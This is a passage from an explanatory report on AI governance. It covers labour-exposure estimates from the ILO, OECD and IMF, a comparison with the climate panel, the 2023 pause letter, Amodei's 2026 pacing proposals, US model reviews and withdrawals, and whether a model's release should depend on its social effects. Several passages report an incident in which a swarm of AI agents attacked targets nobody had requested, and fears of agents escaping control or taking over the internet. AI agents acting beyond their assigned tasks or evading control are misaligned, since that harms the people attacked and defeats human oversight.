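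Most of the economic research covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The panel warned that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The Stanford study, for example, relies on payroll records, so however well it was done, it could not include a street trader in Lagos who has none.

Agreement between the UN panel and the safety report is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two were independent. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the safety report. The UN panel also cites the safety report repeatedly, and both rely on many of the same studies.

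### The OECD and the International Labour Organization

The OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO) produce some of the figures that the panels use. The OECD combines national surveys of firms with at least ten employees, which show that the share using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. These surveys allow rough comparisons between countries, but not with the American BTOS, which includes the smallest employers. The OECD also collects news reports of harm involving AI. These reports can alert officials to a new kind of incident, but their number may rise only because journalists become more interested.

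The ILO, a UN agency run jointly by governments, employers and unions, published a global estimate of exposure to generative AI in May 2025. Its researchers started with nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. They asked 1,640 workers to score how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, then discussed the scores with international experts. They used the results and a language model to score the tasks in the international list of occupations. They then grouped occupations by their average score and by how much the scores varied between tasks, and used employment statistics to count the workers in each group.

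They found that one worker in four was in an occupation with some exposure and 3.3 per cent were in the most exposed group. If the world has about 3.5 billion workers, that group contains roughly 115 million people. It includes 4.7 per cent of employed women and 2.4 per cent of employed men, largely because women do more clerical work. In high-income countries, 34 per cent of workers had some exposure, compared with 11 per cent in low-income countries.

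None of these percentages is a forecast of job losses. The ILO did not estimate how many employers would adopt AI or when, what would happen to pay, or how many new jobs would appear. It also assumed that people in the same occupation do much the same tasks everywhere, but a bank clerk in a town with frequent power cuts may handle far more paper than one in Warsaw.

An International Monetary Fund study that both panels use estimates that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, while the ILO bases its thresholds on how automatable the tasks are. A minister could therefore cite 60, 34 or 3.3 per cent from a respectable source, although the 3.3 per cent figure is global and covers only the most exposed group.

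### The comparison with the climate panel

Both AI panels resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The IPCC is much larger, with 234 authors assessing more than 14,000 publications for its 2021 volume on physical science.

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the members but can't change the findings |
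| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year | A year |
| How authors express uncertainty | Defined terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent | Ordinary words and lists of missing evidence | Ordinary words and lists of missing evidence |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes. But a government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dismiss later. No government has approved the AI panels' findings in this way, so the United States could oppose the UN panel without contradicting findings it had approved.

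The IPCC's timetable of about seven years would be too slow for useful assessments of AI. According to the UN panel, one study found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which is an increase of 3.3 to 8 times a year. Even at the slower rate, the length would double 12 times in seven years, increasing about 4,000 times, though the rate may change.

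Annual reports are too infrequent for some purposes. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as the reason for publishing a shorter update in October 2025. A second followed in November. The UN panel plans short briefs on subjects such as child safety. Updates help less when the underlying research is slow. For example, the figure of 15 per cent for young American workers was already about a year old when the UN panel published it, and the Stanford team updated it the following month.

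Evidence about language models also goes out of date faster than evidence in climate science. A temperature reading from 1990 is still useful because carbon dioxide warms the air the same way it did then. The IPCC's work on economic damage and policy is a closer parallel, because its results depend on how societies respond and experts disagree about the models used.

Access to data is a bigger difference. Public agencies run most weather stations and many climate satellites, and scientists can check one another's calculations. The UN panel said that government experts mostly see the test results that AI developers choose to share, and that there is no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Neither AI panel can compel a company to disclose anything, so both can only list the missing figures. The UN panel concluded that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard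 to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give them more access.

### Influence on policy

Historians can trace the IPCC's influence through formal decisions. Its first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention. In 2015 governments asked the panel to study warming of 1.5°C, and it reported three years later.

The AI panels have a much shorter record. Developers made their voluntary promise to share usage data at the New Delhi summit, two weeks after the 2026 safety report noted that such data were scarce, but the timing doesn't show that the report prompted the promise. The influence of the 2025 edition is clearer in California. Experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice cited it, and legislators drew on their recommendations for SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans. That law concerns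 catastrophic risks, though, and doesn't require anyone to measure effects on jobs or loneliness.

At the launch of the UN panel's report, Guterres told governments "do not wait" and said "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The second statement fits the panel's findings on sexual deepfakes better than those on employment, where the members said that they did not know. Governments received the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but the forum cannot make binding rules. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Governments will review their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation the same year, and could use that review to formally adopt the panel's findings on statistics and access to company data.

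## How governments have answered calls to pause

The international panels summarise what researchers know, but they don't tell governments what to do while evidence is missing. AI researchers and, more recently, the heads of the largest AI companies have proposed slowing the technology down. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a time, while pacing slows it or makes each step depend on checks. No government has imposed a general pause, but several set up testing bodies after the first call for a pause, and American officials have since held back individual models.

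### The March 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

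Those who called for a pause worried about machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, as well as about losing control of AI. They also asked for independent audits, public money for safety research, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Such institutions would have needed much the same data that economists requested from the Labor Department two years later.

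A six-month pause would have given statisticians little time to prepare. It would have ended in September 2023, the month the Census Bureau first asked about AI in a survey it runs every two weeks. Firms would also have kept adopting GPT-4, because the signatories wanted to stop only the training of new models.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others called it sensationalist and said it distracted from existing harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wanted an indefinite pause. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Musk's signature also invited suspicion because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, 13 days earlier.

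In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), later argued that researchers could not have used the time well because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for safety research, but it applies less to research on jobs, because economists could have recorded how firms worked before AI no matter how weak the models were.

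### What the letter changed

No major laboratory announced a pause. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. It is harder to tell what governments would have done without the letter.

The clearest official response came from twelve members of the European Parliament involved in negotiating the AI Act. In April 2023, they wrote that some of the pause letter's statements were too alarming but that they agreed with its core message. They asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit, and promised rules for very powerful AI. The pause letter evidently prompted theirs, though EU governments had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems.

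Italy went further, but to enforce privacy law rather than to answer calls for a pause. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority also objected to the lack of age checks.

The British government first announced its Foundation Model Taskforce on 13 March 2023, nine days before the letter appeared, so the taskforce did not begin as a response to it. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April. The letter may still have affected the taskforce's work through its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed it. The April announcement was largely about helping Britain build and adopt safe AI, but under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangers.

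Britain announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June, eleven weeks after the letter and eight days after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement seems at least as likely as the letter to have influenced the summit.

At the summit in November 2023, several governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing models before release. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks such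 as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered economic and social effects as well as security. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists privacy, discrimination and labour disruption among the order's subjects. Developers of very large models had to report the results of their safety tests. Biden also told his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Labor Department to examine how agencies could support displaced workers. The advisers published an analysis in July 2024, but companies could release models regardless of its findings. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

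The White House had published principles for AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the order did not depend on the letter. The letter probably made it easier for politicians to treat AI as urgent, but there is much less evidence that it determined what they did.

### From a ban to pacing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Companies could still develop weaker models. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, signed the statement, as did the businessman Richard Branson. Opponents replied that a ban would be hard to enforce because nobody could say exactly where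 superintelligence begins.

No government adopted the ban, but individual legislators introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in Congress. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without the government's help. The American bill faces the same January deadline as the bills on employment data.

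On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies sent the US government a letter asking it to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Such tools might include a way to check that a rival's data centres were not training a larger model, without revealing the rival's trade secrets. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

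Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, saying that the industry had to slow down. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

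Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones such as China. Amodei named serious economic disruption as one of AI's risks, but the evaluators would mainly check safety practices and report incidents, not measure effects on jobs.

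Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slower pace. The four biggest laboratories all took this position within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Other companies disagreed, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that train most large models, dismissed the risks as overblown.

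### The American government's reply

President Trump rejected calls to pause AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He argued that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and he called the warnings a hoax. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

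The investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out newer rivals. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company that earns $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up that earns $50 million would spend 40 per cent. A law could avoid this burden on start-ups by covering only the largest models, as the EU's computing threshold roughly does. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, so exempting them would leave that concern unaddressed.

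Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". One company doesn't need permission to slow down, but competition law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to limit what they develop. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

According to Sacks, the companies had a selfish motive too, since they could owe huge damages if their products enabled a major cyberattack. The threat of lawsuits may make them more careful about security, but it gives them little reason to consider effects on employment, because a bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with a lawful product generally can't sue the developer.

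Trump's formal response was an agreement with the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

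Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, objected to self-regulation on 17 September, 12 days before the accord. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that those supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank. He also noted that Amodei had not delayed Anthropic's stock market listing despite his concern. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argued that the critical barrier to oversight is distrust of the industry, including the safety advocates who come from it.

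Congress did not pass a law either. Garekar found that party leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans. The proposals ranged from rules on biological and nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligence. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Democratic leaders support legislation, but they would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a Trump veto.

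### A wait between one model and the next

On 30 November 2026, the company leaders tried again to get governments to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can build AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving government the power to block training or releases.

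Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. His proposed wait would restrict only the use of a finished model to help build the next one. If a company needed 180 days to build each model, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 270 days and slow progress by a third. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days and slow progress by three quarters. The rule would therefore have the most effect when progress was fastest, as Amodei wants. The real slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

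As VandeHei and Allen describe it, the company could still sell the new model during the wait. Employers could start using it immediately, so workers would benefit only from the delay to later models.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anthropic had also voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Sacks repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic, though his main rivals were also asking for limits.

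Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger of AI seriously, objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What American officials did in practice

Trump's government was more willing to intervene than his speeches suggested. In June 2026 he signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that lets companies give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

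The same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar. They used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, because the United States had no AI safety law. The withdrawal lasted from 12 June to 1 July.

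That action makes the review less voluntary than it looks. The 19-day withdrawal was shorter than the longest possible review, but losing a product customers already depend on usually does more damage than releasing it late, so a sensible company would submit its next model to the government first. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026 calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The public cannot easily judge how it works. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

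The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, also has a role. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention a pause when they announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption.

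Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the agency disputed part of this account, the claim that it had asked companies to pause the research. Even if it did ask, the request concerned one field of mathematics and was much narrower than the pause the 2023 signatories wanted.

VandeHei also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name his sources, but the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows that officials were willing to pull models back. Secrecy may be necessary when a test reveals how to attack a bank, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally or learning which risks they consider.

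### The independence of the US testing centre

The official US testing centre is small and has become less open. It was renamed again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress spent more than twice as much on the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation.

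The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

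Both could happen, but the loss of public reports is harder to defend. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results so that buyers and rival manufacturers can see how each car performed. If the centre reports its findings only to the White House, employers choosing a model and academics studying one can't use them, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials ignored them.

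### Europe and China

The European Union had stronger legal powers than the United States when the 2026 warnings came. The Commission had gained the power to enforce the AI Act against model developers in August, six weeks before Amodei's first essay. But the EU had also given companies more time to comply. In July 2025, dozens of European executives asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. The Commission refused at first, but a year later the EU postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems.

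Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in late 2026 for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. Most governments could accept such a principle, but it would restrict development only if they also agreed on limits and on how to check one another's laboratories.

China requires a form of review before release, though it didn't introduce this in response to calls for a pause. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This shows that a government can review many models before release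 without stopping the industry, but most of the tests concern the content of the models' output.

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have barely started to cooperate. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help one country warn the other about an out-of-control swarm of AI agents, but it would not limit what either country trains. Garekar thought wider cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

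### Which effects officials examined

Governments have sometimes studied AI's economic and social effects or had the power to stop a release, but they have rarely combined the two.

| Measure | Main subject | Economic or social effects | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | Safety, privacy and discrimination | A separate report on the labour market | No |
| British AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities | Research on persuasion and attachment | No |
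| US review since June 2026 | Security, as far as is known | None made public | Not under the order |
| US export controls in June 2026 | Cybersecurity safeguards | None known | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks | Mostly left for the company to identify | Yes |
| Chinese registration | Content, discrimination and privacy | No forecast of job losses | Yes |

No government is publicly known to have held back a language model because of its likely effect on employment. Italy came closest to acting on a social concern when it objected to OpenAI's lack of age checks, which the company was able to address within weeks by changing the product. A company can't change a model that easily to protect bookkeepers' jobs, because the abilities that threaten those jobs are the ones customers pay for.

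The American reviews may broaden. Trump has asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks, which could cover employment. But he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his task force on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The Labor Department's research hub, which is supposed to study jobs, has no known role in reviewing models before release.

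This emphasis on security partly reflects what the companies asked for. The 2023 signatories listed propaganda and lost jobs among their main reasons for a pause. Amodei's 2026 case for slowing down was mostly about agents escaping control, though he also argued that slower progress would leave more time for public debate about how society should use AI.

### Whether release should depend on social effects

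A government could go further and require an assessment of economic and social effects before allowing a model's release. One argument for this is that some effects are hard to reverse. A firm that has dismissed its junior staff and rebuilt its work around a model will not rehire them just because a study two years later finds the change harmful.

The requirement would also help officials get data, little of which companies have shared voluntarily. A government has the most leverage just before a release, when the company wants something from it. It could insist on regular usage figures from the day of release, and use the time before then to record employment and pay in the occupations most likely to change.

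Another argument is about fairness, since developers and their customers choose to take part but an illustrator who loses commissions doesn't. Environmental law gives a factory's neighbours a chance to object before construction, and people whose work a model could replace have a similar interest in being heard.

The main objection is that nobody can measure these effects before release. A drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand patients because it works similarly in each of them. A model's effect on employment depends on how thousands of firms use it and whether their customers buy more as prices fall. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, economists still disagree about how much of the fall in young workers' employment AI has caused. Officials would have to rely on exposure scores, which could justify blocking almost any useful model or none.

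Delaying a model's release also has an economic cost. Suppose a new model would raise American output by 0.1 per cent for as long as people used it. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $30 billion a year, so a 90-day assessment would cost about $7.4 billion. If the assessment had a one-in-ten chance of preventing some harm, the harm would have to cost more than $74 billion to justify the wait. Large-scale unemployment could easily cost more than that, but the assessment could help prevent it only if officials trusted its forecast enough to act on it.

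Blocking one model may achieve little if employers can buy a similar one elsewhere. It would also give officials a power that is easy to abuse. Professions could lobby to keep out models that threatened their fees, and a president could favour companies that supported him. Such abuse is a practical concern given the state of the American testing centre.

Given these objections, a pass-or-fail test of social effects looks like a mistake with current methods. Such a test is better suited to security, because testers can try to make a model carry out a cyberattack before anyone else has access to it. But a government could still allow a release only if the company agrees to let researchers measure the social effects. The release would go ahead regardless of the forecasts, but the company would have to supply usage data and offer the model to some randomly chosen business customers a few months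 before the rest.

Such a rule would cover the models that matter most today, since the leading developers sell access through their own services and can control who gets it first. It would not work for downloadable models, because once the files are public the developer cannot choose or count the first users.
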